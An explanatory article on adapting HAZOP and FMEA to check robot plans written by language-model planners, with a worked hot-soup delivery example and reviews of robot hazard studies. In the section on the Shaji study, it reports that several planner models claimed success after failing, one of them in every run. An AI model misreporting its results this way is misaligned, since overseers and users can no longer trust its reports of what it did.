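# Using HAZOP and FMEA to check robot plans written by language models

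## HAZOP, FMEA and robots that plan with language models

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers reviews a design one part at a time, looking for ways it could depart from what its designers intended. The chemical industry developed the method in the 1960s and still relies on it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. Engineers normally apply both methods to things that stay the same for years, such as refineries. But when a robot takes orders in ordinary language, a language model turns each request into a short list of actions, often one that nobody has written before, and the robot carries it out. Some of these lists will be dangerous, and researchers have begun to ask whether HAZOP and FMEA can find the danger before the robot moves.

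### A pipe and the word "reverse"

A plant can make ethanolamine by reacting ethylene oxide with ammonia dissolved in water, with each reactant piped to the reactor from its own tank. A HAZOP team would study one part of this system, or *node*, at a time. For the ethylene oxide pipe, the team would write down the *design intent*, which is that ethylene oxide flows from the tank to the reactor at a set rate. It would then work through a fixed list of short prompts, called *guide words*, and combine them with a *parameter* such as flow, pressure or temperature. A combination that makes physical sense is a *deviation* from the design intent. For example, "reverse" and "flow" give reverse flow, in which material travels from the reactor back towards the tank.

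The team then looks for a cause. Perhaps the feed pump stops and the pressure in the reactor pushes liquid back up the line. The consequence would be ammonia in the ethylene oxide tank, where the two would react outside the reactor. The pipe already has safeguards, which are the pump itself and non-return valves that let liquid through in only one direction. If the team thinks these are too weak, it agrees on an action and names the person responsible for it.

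The example is a real accident, retold from a 1968 publication in Imperial Chemical Industries' *Safety Newsletter No 79*, which the company's petrochemicals division circulated in August 1975. Ammonia flowed back through several non-return valves in series and bypassed the pump through a relief valve that discharged into the suction line. It reacted with 30 cubic metres of ethylene oxide. The tank burst, and the vapour cloud exploded and caused destruction over a wide area. The newsletter advises against relying on non-return valves alone where a reaction can be that violent. It recommends feeding the reactant through a small intermediate tank, so that any backflow meets only a little of it, and measuring the pressure drop along the pipe, so that a valve shuts automatically when the drop gets too low.

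The basic list has seven guide words. The meanings below follow the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), and the examples apply the words to the ethanolamine plant.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No ethylene oxide reaches the reactor |
| More | Quantitative increase | Ethylene oxide flows too fast |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Ethylene oxide flows too slowly |
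| As well as | The intent, plus something extra | Water travels along with the ethylene oxide |
| Part of | Only some of the intent | The ammonia line delivers water with no ammonia in it |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intent | Ammonia flows back into the ethylene oxide tank |
| Other than | Something quite different | The tank holds the wrong chemical |

Each finding becomes one row of a worksheet. The guidelines include a sample study of a fictitious kerosene refinery, and one of its rows also concerns reverse flow. The node is a condenser attached to a distillation column. The cause is that both cool down after a shutdown, and the consequence is that they suck air in through the vent, which could form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start-up. The row lists no safeguards. The recommendation is "Consider nitrogen purge", with the initials of the engineer who has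 to follow it up. After the meeting, a more detailed analysis led to the choice of a continuous nitrogen bleed during shutdowns. Detailed solutions are deliberately left until later because the meeting is for finding problems, and a team that stops to solve each one will not finish reviewing the drawing.

A checklist is quicker than working through guide words, but it has a practical drawback, described in Imperial Chemical Industries' *Safety Newsletter No.96* from February 1977. People do not spot hazards that are missing from the list, so the list grows until it is so long that they are reluctant to use it. Guide words avoid this problem because they name kinds of departure from an intention instead of specific hazards. The team has to work out what each departure would mean at the pipe being examined, so the result depends heavily on the team.

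### The team, its documents and the origin of the method

The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends a HAZOP team of about five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, the team could include an independent chairperson with experience of the method, the design engineer, a process engineer, an electrical engineer, an instrument engineer and the manager who will run the plant. Someone other than the chairperson should keep the minutes. At least one member needs the authority to approve design changes, including expensive ones.

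A HAZOP team works mainly from the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of the plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, also list layout diagrams, safety data sheets for the materials, heat and material balances, provisional operating instructions and the procedures for start-up and emergency shutdown. During the meeting, someone marks the pipe under study with dotted lines in a pale felt pen, then colours it in fully once the team has gone through every guide word. The fully coloured drawing shows the team that it has covered the whole plant, but not whether it has thought of every cause.

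A HAZOP study is slow. Haugen and Rausand recommend keeping each session under two hours because people tire, and a medium-sized plant, with around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs about 40 meetings. An early study has more influence on the design, but the method needs a fairly complete design to work on, so most teams do it as a final check when the detailed drawings are ready.

Haugen and Rausand date the start of HAZOP to 1963, at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates it to 1964 and the first use of the fully developed method to 1968, on a boiler plant. Crawley says the method started in ICI's heavy organic chemicals division, on the design of a phenol plant, and grew out of method study, a technique for questioning how people carry out a piece of work. ICI had commercial reasons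 to want it, because one of its new plants had taken about three years to reach full capacity and it had abandoned another within six months of start-up. The wider industry took up HAZOP after the 1974 disaster at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people, and the petroleum, food and water industries followed, according to the UK Ministry of Defence.

A later variant, the *procedure HAZOP*, comes close to what a robot needs. Its nodes are the steps in a written set of instructions. Haugen and Rausand describe how the team breaks the procedure into steps, states the intention of each and applies the guide words to that intention, with additions such as "too early" or "step omitted". Crawley reports a case, also discussed in the 2015 edition of the industry's best-practice guide, in which a study followed a fatal accident in a batch process. Operators in that process added chemicals according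 to a written procedure. One unexpected finding was that the original procedure was itself dangerous. A team can evidently learn something by applying guide words to a list of actions, even when every valve and pump works properly.

### FMEA: starting from the component

FMEA is the older of the two methods, and engineers usually trace it to American military procedures of the late 1940s. It works in the opposite direction from HAZOP, starting with the ways a component can fail and tracing their effects. For one of the non-return valves on the ethylene oxide line, the analyst lists the *failure modes*, which are sticking open, sticking shut and leaking. For each of these, the analyst records how anyone would detect it, which other equipment it affects and how, and what the safety systems would do in response. The analyst then does the same for the next component.

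Analysts using FMEA pay little attention to the cause of a failure. According to the New South Wales Department of Planning, if a failure can occur, the analyst assumes that it has and works out whether the plant can tolerate it, or whether the equipment that still works can keep the process under control. A HAZOP team would work in the opposite direction, starting with reverse flow and looking for causes until it found the valve that sticks open. In many industries, FMEA analysts also score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which to deal with first.

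The ethylene oxide accident shows what FMEA leaves out. An analyst who considers the non-return valves one at a time will conclude that the plant can tolerate any one of them sticking open, because another still holds. Every row of the table looks acceptable, yet the ammonia gets through when several valves fail together. According to the Department, FMEA finds single failures that play a large part in accidents but is poor at finding combinations. It also tends to treat human error as equipment failure. The relief valve may have worked perfectly when it let the ammonia past the pump, since relief valves are meant to open under pressure. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), addresses dangers like this, in which nothing has broken, by looking for commands that are unsafe in a particular context.

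### From an instruction to a list of skills

A robot that plans with a language model has a fixed set of *skills*, which are actions it can already perform, such as driving to a named place or grasping an object. The language model, called the *planner*, receives as text the user's instruction, a description of the scene, and a list of the skills and the arguments each one takes. It outputs a *plan*, an ordered list of calls to those skills. For "put the mug away" the plan might be move_to(table), grasp(mug), move_to(shelf), place(mug, shelf). Conventional software then turns each call into motion, so the language model does not control the motors directly.

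Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, built a compact system of this kind in simulation, with an arm on a mobile base in a flat with a kitchen and a living room. A skill called Look-Around returns a written list of the objects nearby and what they are standing on. Move-To, Grab and Place do the physical work, and each returns a message that reports success or gives the reason for failure. The model reads this message before it makes the next call, so it can pick another shelf if the first is full. The researchers did not program this replanning as a separate routine; it came out of the model's ordinary reasoning. The actions the robot carries out can therefore differ from the plan at the start of the task, which complicates checking the plan in advance.

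The team gave four models two tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. Three of the models succeeded in every run and the fourth, Qwen3 Coder, in 80% of 400 runs. The second task was to swap the mug and the cube, which requires a temporary place for one of them because the robot can hold only one object. Success rates ranged from 44.4% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had only 16 runs. All four models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a planner can do now.

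Two other observations are more relevant to safety. Three of the models sometimes reported success after they had failed, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, reported success in every run, including the quarter of the swaps that went wrong. A planner's own report is therefore weak evidence of what the robot has done. The second observation is that many of the models tried to pick up the television in the first task, which was to put "all the objects" away. The simulation did not permit this, so the Grab call failed and the robot went on to the mug. No component had failed before that call, and the model had made a valid call to a working skill in response to an instruction that a person would have understood differently.

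The skills already contained some checks. Grab reports a failure if the object does not exist, if it is out of reach or if the robot is already holding something. Place reports a failure if the robot is holding nothing, cannot reach the spot or finds it occupied. These checks all test whether the action can work, and a mug full of boiling water could pass every one of them. In HAZOP's terms, the skills have some protection against operability problems and none against hazards. I think that is roughly what one should expect from software written to get the robot to finish its task.

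Robots of this kind are still a small part of what people buy. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives the latest count from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The count covers service robots regardless of the software that plans their work. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half of them move goods, and the next largest groups are hospitality robots and floor cleaners. Sales of consumer service robots rose by 37%. Humanoids, the machines manufacturers most often present as general-purpose helpers, sold about 7,000 full-size units. Most of their current uses are specialised, many need a remote human operator, and the federation lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use. Household robots that accept any request are therefore not yet a mass product in 2026, so there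 is still some time to work out how to check them.

### Harm, hazard and the state of the standards

Engineers who assess machines take their vocabulary from ISO 12100 (*Safety of machinery — General principles for design — Risk assessment and risk reduction*), the general machinery safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Harm* is physical injury or damage to health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. Boiling water in a mug is a hazard even in an empty kitchen. When a robot carries the mug past a child, there is a hazardous situation, and a scald would be the harm. HAZOP documents often use "hazard" more loosely, for the deviation itself. ISO's meaning is more useful for a robot, because the hazards in a kitchen are mostly there before the robot arrives,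 and its plan determines who comes near them. However, ISO's definition of harm leaves out damage to pets, property and the environment, which matters in a home.

The relevant standards are being revised. ISO 12100 is still in its 2010 edition, which does not cover all the requirements of the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, according to the Italian compliance site Certifico. The site also reports that voting on a third draft of its successor closed on 15 September 2026. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the revision adds cybersecurity and protection against corruption. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to service robots in both personal and commercial use. It reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, according to the Albanian standards body DPS, and was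 still awaiting approval in mid-2026. Only ISO 10218, for industrial robots, has a finished new edition, published in early 2025. It is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), and The Robot Report notes that it absorbs the formerly separate specification for robots that work alongside people.

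### One plant, many plans

A chemical plant goes through its HAZOP before anyone builds it. The engineers work from finished drawings over weeks of meetings, and a named colleague follows up each action. Their analysis holds until somebody modifies the plant. A household robot may have a new plan for every request, and a different one a minute later if a grasp fails, so it is impractical to convene eight engineers to review each plan.

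Still, a robot's plan has much in common with the procedures that a procedure HAZOP examines. It consists of separate steps in a definite order, and someone could state the intention of each. The robot's skills are somewhat like components, and an analyst could list their failures in advance. But there is no team to review the plan, no settled drawing to work from and little time. What would it take to analyse each plan for the room where the robot will carry it out, early enough to change what the robot does?

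## Applying guide words to the steps of a robot plan

Procedure HAZOP treats each step of a set of written instructions as a node, so it is the obvious method to borrow for a robot's plan. It needs some adapting because plant engineers write procedures in full sentences for people who know the equipment, while a robot's plan consists of a few skill names and arguments.

### Procedure HAZOP

Haugen and Rausand describe procedure HAZOP as a flexible method for finding human errors and technical failures in any sequence of operations. The team applies guide words to the intention of each step and to its *boundary conditions*, the circumstances in which the step takes place. The team can replace the seven basic guide words with a list that goes back to the human-factors specialist Barry Kirwan and includes "unclear", "wrong action", "incorrect information", "step in wrong place" and "interference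 effects from others".

Some of Kirwan's guide words are for checking the written procedure itself. The team uses "unclear" to check for ambiguous wording and "wrong action" to check for instructions that are themselves wrong. Both checks make sense for a robot plan. In a house with two daughters, the phrase "my daughter" is unclear, so a robot could carry out every step correctly and still go to the wrong room.

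A shorter form uses just two guide words, "omit" and "incorrect". For each step, the team asks what happens if the operator leaves it out and what happens if the operator does it wrongly. A five-step plan then needs only ten questions. However, "incorrect" covers the wrong object, the wrong amount and the wrong moment, so the team has to think of these possibilities itself.

Beginners often write down a cause or a consequence instead of the deviation. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, gives two examples from maintenance procedures. If the step is to replace a non-return valve, "reverse" suggests that someone installs the valve backwards, but a novice might write "improper maintenance", which is a cause. If the step is to replace a gasket, "other than" suggests a gasket of the wrong specification, but a novice might write "leak", which is a consequence. It is easy to make the same mistake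 with a robot plan by writing "the child gets burned", which is a consequence. An analyst who starts there will record only the causes that come to mind. Starting from a deviation, such as "the robot puts the bowl down half over the edge of the table", lets the analyst look for both its causes and its consequences.

Primatech also warns that teams miss scenarios when they pick parameters from a checklist without first working out the full design intent. This is a bigger problem for a robot than for a refinery. The call place(bowl, table) gives an object and a destination, but omits that the bowl should end up level, away from the edge and within reach of the person who will eat from it. Someone has to supply those intentions before the team can use guide words to find deviations from them.

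### Conditions and messages in place of temperature and pressure

Procedure HAZOP leaves the team to decide which properties of a step to vary. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) offers a fixed set for robots that work close to people. HAZOP-UML takes these properties from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation that software engineers use to draw what a system does. Robot developers often draw these diagrams anyway.

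A *use case* is one service that the robot provides, such as helping a patient stand up. Each has preconditions that must hold before the robot starts, postconditions that should hold when it finishes, and invariants that must hold throughout. Six guide words apply to every condition. The table applies them to a precondition for a robotic walking aid, "the robot is in front of the patient". The example for "no" is Guiochet's, and the others follow his definitions.

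| Guide word | Meaning for a condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not check the condition, so it may be true or false | The patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position |
| Other than | The robot takes a false condition to be true, or a true one to be false | The robot is off to one side but registers that it is in front |
| As well as | The robot checks correctly, but something unexpected is also true | The robot is in front of the patient, and so is a footstool |
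| Part of | The robot checks only some of the condition | The robot checks its distance but not its direction |
| Early | The robot checks too soon | The patient shifts along the seat after the check |
| Late | The robot checks too late | The patient is already half standing |

The standing-up service has nine conditions, which gives 54 possible deviations. One precondition is that the battery has enough charge for the patient to stand up and sit down again. Under the guide word "no", the battery is too low but the robot starts anyway and stops halfway, and the patient may lose balance and fall. The analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption beforehand and using the lowest plausible estimate of the charge. Under "other than", the battery has enough charge but the robot's reading is too low, so the robot does not start and the patient is confused. The analyst rated the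 severity of this deviation as "none" and made no recommendation.

UML also has *sequence diagrams*, which show the messages that pass between a person and a robot in chronological order. A message can be a spoken command, a button press or physical contact, such as the patient gripping the handles. It may carry *arguments*, such as how hard the patient pulls. Guiochet gives each message five attributes, each with its own guide words.

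| Attribute | Guide words | What they mean for a robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No, other than, as well as, more than, less than, before, after, part of, reverse | The robot skips the action, does a different one or does an extra one; it repeats it too often or too seldom; it acts before or after its turn; it does only some of a set of actions, or does them in reverse order |
| Timing | As well as, early, later | The robot acts at the right time and again at a wrong one, or too early or too late by the clock |
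| Arguments | No, more, less, as well as, part of, other than | A value is missing, too high or too low; there are extra values; some values are missing; the values are of the wrong type or number |
| Sender and receiver | No, other than, as well as, reverse, more, less | The message never arrives, goes to the wrong recipient or an extra one, travels the wrong way, or reaches too many or too few recipients |
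| Guard condition | No, other than, as well as, part of, late | As for the conditions above, but for a check attached to a single action |

Guiochet's definition of "other than" for arguments is too narrow for a household robot. It covers values of the wrong type or number, which are typical software errors, but a language model is more likely to give a value of the right type that refers to the wrong thing, such as the wrong bowl. The basic HAZOP meaning of "other than", something quite different from the intent, covers that error, so it is better for plans.

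### "Bring the hot soup to my daughter"

Suppose a parent gives a household robot this instruction and the planner produces five calls:

1. move_to(kitchen)
2. grasp(bowl)
3. move_to(bedroom)
4. place(bowl, table)
5. say(daughter, "Your soup is here")

An analyst adds four conditions. The daughter must be awake before the robot starts. While the robot carries the bowl, the bowl must stay level and nobody may be in the robot's path. At the end, the bowl must be on the table within the daughter's reach.

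Each of the five calls has nine guide words for order, three for timing and six for arguments, or 18 in total. This count leaves out sender and receiver, because every call goes from one planner to one robot, and guard conditions, because the plan has none yet. Each of the four conditions has six guide words, so there are 5 × 18 + 4 × 6 = 114 deviations. The table shows eight of them.

| Step or condition | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result | Response |
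|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasp(bowl) | Other than (arguments) | The robot picks up another bowl, whose soup contains nuts | The daughter has an allergic reaction | Confirm which bowl before leaving the kitchen |
| move_to(bedroom) | As well as (order) | The robot also makes an emergency stop on the way | Hot soup slops onto a child in front of it | Limit speed and braking while the robot carries hot liquid |
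| place(bowl, table) | Part of (arguments) | The call gives the bowl but no surface | The skill fails and the robot waits beside the child, holding hot soup | Take the bowl back to the kitchen if placing fails |
| say(daughter, …) | Before (order) | The robot announces the soup while it is still in the hall | The daughter runs out and collides with it | Speak only once the bowl is on the table |
| The daughter is awake | Other than | The robot takes her to be awake when she is asleep | She turns over and knocks the bowl onto herself | Check again at the bedside |
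| move_to(kitchen) | Later (timing) | The robot sets off late | The soup is cooler | None |
| move_to(bedroom) | More (arguments) | None, since a bedroom is not a quantity | None | None |
| place(bowl, table) | Reverse (order) | The robot tries to put the bowl down before picking it up | The skill reports that the robot is holding nothing | None |

The last three rows reveal no problem that needs fixing, each for a different reason. Setting off late is a real deviation, but it is harmless and makes a scald less likely. "More bedroom" has no meaning. Placing the bowl before grasping it would be a problem, but the Place skill that Shaji and colleagues built already returns a failure when the robot's hand is empty. An analyst has to read all three rows to find this out, and rows like these make up most of the work in this kind of study.

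*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompted a language model to look for hazards by combining the physical properties of the things in an instruction. In one example, a child darts in front of a robot delivering hot soup. The robot makes an emergency stop to avoid a collision, and the soup scalds the child. The system proposed limiting the robot's deceleration whenever it carries something hot. An analyst can find the same hazard using the guide word "as well as", but only if they remember that the robot has an emergency stop, which does not appear in the plan.

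The plan also leaves out the daughter's actions. A sequence diagram of the same task would include a message for her reaching out and taking the bowl, which is probably when a scald is most likely. HAZOP-UML treats people's actions as sources of hazard, just like the robot's. A planner lists only what the robot will do, so an analyst who works from its output alone cannot apply "early" or "other than" to what the child does.

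The timing guide words have the opposite problem. A plan is an ordered list without clock times, so "early" adds little to "before" until somebody states when each step should happen. This overlap affects 15 of the 114 deviations.

The number of deviations grows in proportion to the length of the plan, but only because the analyst considers one deviation at a time. Doubling the steps and conditions raises the count from 114 to 228, which is still manageable. Some accidents need two things to go wrong together, as when ammonia got past several non-return valves in series. The 114 deviations form 6,441 pairs, which is too many to work through for a simple soup task.

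### Three studies on real robots

Guiochet reports three applications of HAZOP-UML, all in French or European research projects with robot manufacturers. The MIRAS robot was a motorised walking frame for elderly people in care centres. It helped them stand up, walk and sit down, and monitored their heartbeat and fatigue. The PHRIENDS robot was a mobile factory machine with an arm that could hand objects to workers. The SAPHARI robot was similar and carried boxes of parts between shelves and workstations in an area people could enter freely.

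| | MIRAS | PHRIENDS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Postdoctoral researcher | Engineer | PhD student |
| Conditions | 45 | 39 | 54 |
| Messages | 52 | 91 | 122 |
| Deviations considered | 993 | 1,694 | 2,520 |
| Judged meaningful | 297 (30%) | 768 (45%) | 152 (6%) |
| Led to a recommendation | 157 | 394 | 86 |
| Hazards found | 16 | 21 | 28 |

The deviation counts are totals for use cases and sequence diagrams. The SAPHARI figures equal exactly 18 deviations per message and six per condition, as in the soup example.

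In each study, one analyst trained by the laboratory did most of the work. The analyst drew the diagrams, checked them with robotics experts and, for MIRAS, with hospital doctors, and then went through the deviations alone. A colleague who already knew the method revised the tables, and the experts discussed the resulting lists of hazards and recommendations. The analyst also kept a list of assumptions for the experts to confirm. According to Guiochet, a single analyst can manage because the diagrams already contain the experts' knowledge. A robot that has just received a request has no such diagrams, and no doctor has looked at its plan.

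Each study took less than half a person-month, including two or three rounds of revision. Half a month is about 80 working hours, so the analysts spent at most two to five minutes on each deviation. At that pace, a person would need up to four hours at the SAPHARI rate, or nine at the MIRAS rate, to review the 114 deviations of the soup plan, which is too long to delay making soup.

Guiochet's laboratory built a prototype tool that takes the UML diagrams and generates worksheets with the guide words already in place, although the three studies used ordinary spreadsheets because the tool was not finished. A program could list the 114 deviations of the soup plan instantly, but deciding what each would mean in that particular house is slow.

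The SAPHARI analyst found a meaning in 6% of the deviations, compared with 45% for PHRIENDS, but still produced the longest list of hazards. Each project had its own robot, diagrams and analyst, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference. Guiochet accepts that analysts may interpret the same guide word differently, as long as they eventually find the hazards. Many deviations also lead to the same hazard. If the rates of the three studies applied to the soup plan, an analyst would judge between 7 and 52 of its 114 deviations to be meaningful. That range is too wide to use as a test of whether the audit was thorough.

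For PHRIENDS, Guiochet also counts how often each guide word produced a meaningful deviation. "No" did so in 75 of 91 uses for the order of messages, and "other than" did so in 98 of 112 uses for arguments and all 95 for conditions. The rates were much lower for "as well as" applied to arguments (2 of 71) and "late" applied to conditions (3 of 39). The analyst never used "less than" for the order of messages, because the diagrams did not specify how often any message should occur.

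These counts give a rough idea of what the short form of procedure HAZOP would miss. "No" and "other than", which correspond fairly closely to the short form's "omit" and "incorrect", account for 391 of the 768 meaningful deviations in PHRIENDS, or about half. The short form would probably do somewhat better, since "incorrect" is broader than "other than" and several deviations can lead to the same hazard. Guiochet notes that some earlier attempts to combine HAZOP with UML used only omission and commission. He kept even the rarely useful guide words in case they are useful for another robot.

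### The walking frame and an earlier analysis

In the MIRAS project, a safety analyst and a group of robotics experts held a workshop to carry out a *preliminary hazard analysis*, a list of hazards that engineers make early in a project. Guiochet compares the results of this simpler method with those of HAZOP-UML in a table of 16 hazards. A row-by-row count shows that the workshop found 8 of them and HAZOP-UML found all 16.

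The workshop found most of what a person would think of on seeing the machine. Its eight hazards included the robot pulling the patient off balance, colliding with the patient, catching clothes in its moving parts and tiring the patient out. These are the eight that only HAZOP-UML found:

- The patient falls for a reason that has nothing to do with the robot.
- The patient falls and the alarm is late or never sounds.
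- The patient has a physiological problem and the alarm is late or never sounds.
- The robot detects a problem but fails to switch to safe mode and keeps moving.
- The robot collides with someone other than the patient.
- The robot gets in the way of medical staff during an intervention.
- The robot moves suddenly while carrying the patient on its seat.
- The robot raises frequent false alarms.

Several of the hazards the workshop missed concern something that fails to happen, such as an alarm or a change of mode. People find it hard to think of such failures unprompted, and applying the guide word "no" makes them consider one at every step. The workshop missed three of the four hazards rated severe in Guiochet's published extract from the hazard list.

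The comparison has weaknesses. The 16 hazards are those that one or both analyses found, so HAZOP-UML's perfect score means only that it missed nothing the workshop had found. Both may have missed other hazards. Guiochet does not say whether the HAZOP-UML analyst had already seen the workshop's list, or how long the workshop took. Given a few days to think, the workshop's experts might have found some of the hazards they missed.

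The table also shows that conditions led to 14 of the 16 hazards and messages to 13. Without the conditions, the analyst would have missed the robot shutting down during use, the failure to switch to safe mode and the obstruction of medical staff. A third type of diagram, which shows the robot's operating modes and the transitions between them, produced another 161 deviations with recommendations but no new hazards.

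This is a problem for anyone auditing a robot plan, because a planner's output resembles the messages and contains no conditions. An analyst who applies guide words only to the five calls in the soup plan leaves out the part of the method that found the most hazards in MIRAS. A person or a program has to write the conditions first, and the quality of the audit will depend on which conditions are included.

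### What the diagrams leave out

The most important limit of HAZOP-UML for a household robot is that its diagrams and worksheets do not include the conditions in which the robot is working. Guiochet gives the example of lighting, since the same scenario could have different deviations and consequences in a bright room and a dim one. He regards this as an open problem. The list of 114 deviations for the soup plan is likewise the same regardless of whether the hall is lit, the floor is wet or a dog is asleep outside the bedroom door.

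An analyst can add the surroundings as further conditions, such as "the floor of the hall is dry", and each condition adds six more deviations. But the analyst must think of the wet floor before any guide word can help, so for the surroundings the method works like a checklist and covers only the hazards the analyst has already thought of.

The older process-industry methods cover surroundings slightly better. Haugen and Rausand's guide words for procedures include "weather", and Kirwan's "interference effects from others" covers people doing other jobs nearby. Primatech recommends *global nodes*, which stand for the whole plant instead of one pipe, so that the team also considers events such as a flood or a power cut. A robot audit could have a node for the whole home, where the analyst asks once per plan about children, pets, visitors and light. Guiochet did not test anything like this.

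HAZOP-UML also leaves out what Guiochet calls "machine" hazards, such as electrocution and explosion, because existing standards already cover them. It is also hard to decide what counts as one hazard, because the word can refer to a cause or to its result, and three different columns of the worksheet could contain it. Guiochet mostly counted effects in the real world, but he listed a fall that the robot causes separately from one that it does not cause, because engineers would prevent them in different ways. The totals of 16, 21 and 28 therefore depend partly on wording, and comparing them across robots means little.

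### Departures from what the user expects

HAZOP and HAZOP-UML measure deviations from a design. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) measures them from what the robot's user expects, to find ethical hazards such as loss of privacy. Its seven guide words are "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never". Participants use them to form questions, such as what would happen if the robot did something earlier than the user expects. This method suits a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language fairly well. Nobody designed the soup plan in advance, so the parent's expectations are the closest thing it has to a design intent.

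The trial took place in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, with a humanoid robot called Ari. The participants set out to assess three of Ari's functions: reminding the user to take medication, offering a video call with a relative when it detects that the user may be lonely, and suggesting stretching exercises after a long period without movement. They had time for only the last two and for Ari's physical design, and recorded 21 ethical hazards. Two were missing from BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots. One is that users may start to doubt their own feelings because the robot keeps prompting them. The other is that they may come to see company as a remedy for something bad instead of a pleasure in itself.

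The 21 entries are quite repetitive. For example, "dehumanisation" appears three times, once for each function and once for the robot's size. The five participants also wrote the paper, which they acknowledge as a source of bias. Most of them thought that four of the seven hazards they found by applying "more" to the video-call function could have come up without the method.

*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues) describes a second workshop with 13 school students aged 13 to 17 and a smaller robot called Pepper. Between them, the two workshops produced three hazards that BS 8611 does not list. The third was "cultural flattening", in which the robot's prompts gradually weaken the user's attachment to their own customs. Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the guide words. This is a self-assessment from a very small group,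 and no comparison group looked for hazards without the guide words.

X-HAZOP adds a method for improving the description of the robot before anyone looks for hazards. The idea is that people without technical training can take part in a hazard analysis only if they understand what the robot does. Participants apply guide words such as "too much", "late" and "never" to a text's plot, characters and point of view to find places where a reader would get lost. Fiction writers in Belfast tried the method on their own work and found it helpful.

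Menon and colleagues got their best results when participants could jump between guide words and follow their own associations instead of finishing one word at a time. That is hard to do in a plan audit that has to run quickly and cover every cell of a table. It may make sense to hold open discussions while engineers are designing the robot's skills, and to check each plan systematically later.

### Guide words and language-model plans

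No published study seems to apply guide words directly to the steps of a plan written by a language model, but researchers have studied related problems.

Some analysts still apply guide words to robots and learning systems by hand. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software, on a robot that supports breast screening. Each node in the analysis is a service, which may involve sensing, deciding or moving. The paper stresses that the result depends on how creatively the analysts think about each guide word. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) treats each operational function of a system as a node and leaves the choice of attributes to experts. In both cases, the analysts know the system's functions before they start.

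Chen and colleagues begin with open-ended household instructions but use no guide words. Their system looks up the properties of each thing in the instruction in a set of expert-written rules, and a language model works out how those properties could combine to hurt someone. The system expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 more specific hazards. This approach is good at finding interactions between things, such as a child's sudden movement and the inertia of soup. But it doesn't work through a list of steps, so it may not check what happens if the robot skips one.

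The closest published system is probably SafeGate, from *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026). Its first stage prompts a language model to fill in a 12-cell matrix that combines three levels of analysis (task, environment and user) with four categories of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential). The environment level covers the layout of the room, the obstacles and the other people present, which HAZOP-UML leaves out. But the model fills in the matrix from the user's command, before any plan exists. In the soup example, it could well flag a hot liquid near a child, but it could not flag a plan in which the robot calls out to the daughter while still carrying the bowl down the hall, because that hazard depends on the order of the steps.

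## Listing how each robot skill and planning stage can fail

To use FMEA on a robot that plans with a language model, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a component. Skills such as grasping, carrying and placing are easy to treat as components because they use the same motors, sensors and software every time. The planner is harder because an analyst can't break a language model down into a list of parts.

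FMEA can be applied to things other than hardware. *Toward a Human-Centered Uml for Risk Analysis* gives each message in a robot system its own row, which lists how the message can go wrong, the causes and the effects. Engineers still use FMEA for machines that work beside people, and *A Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) risk assessment template* (2026) proposes a standard form for collaborative robots.

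### Skills and planning stages as components

A bystander could see most of the ways a skill can fail. When grasping a box, the robot can miss it or hold it too weakly. While carrying the box, the robot can tilt it or swing it into someone. When placing the box, the robot can leave it half over an edge or fail to release it.

A skill can fail because of a fault in the robot's hardware. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at George Mason University, describes a simulator for studying what happens when household robots break down. It lists 19 types of failure: seven in the motors and joints, six in the sensors, three in the gripper and three in the power supply. Many of these can cause the same skill failure and so belong in the same row of a table of skills. For example, a worn gripper or a drop in voltage could make a box slip. The list also separates sudden failures from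 gradual ones, which helps in judging how easily each can be detected, because a grip that weakens over weeks gives some warning, unlike a power cut.

The planner's work can be divided into the four stages used in *SafeMind* (2025). The paper introduces test tasks for each stage, 5,558 instructions with images in total, and reports how several language models performed on them. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

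| Stage | What the planner does | Example of a failure | Tasks GPT-4o handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task understanding | Works out what the person wants | It agrees to pour hot water near a dog | 10.3% |
| Perception of the scene | Works out what is in the room | It turns on a microwave with a cat inside | 19.1% |
| Plan generation | Chooses the steps and their order | It turns on the stove before filling the pot | 61.1% |
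| Low-level action | Turns the steps into calls to skills | It adds the oil three steps after lighting the stove, when the instruction allowed two | 89.7% |

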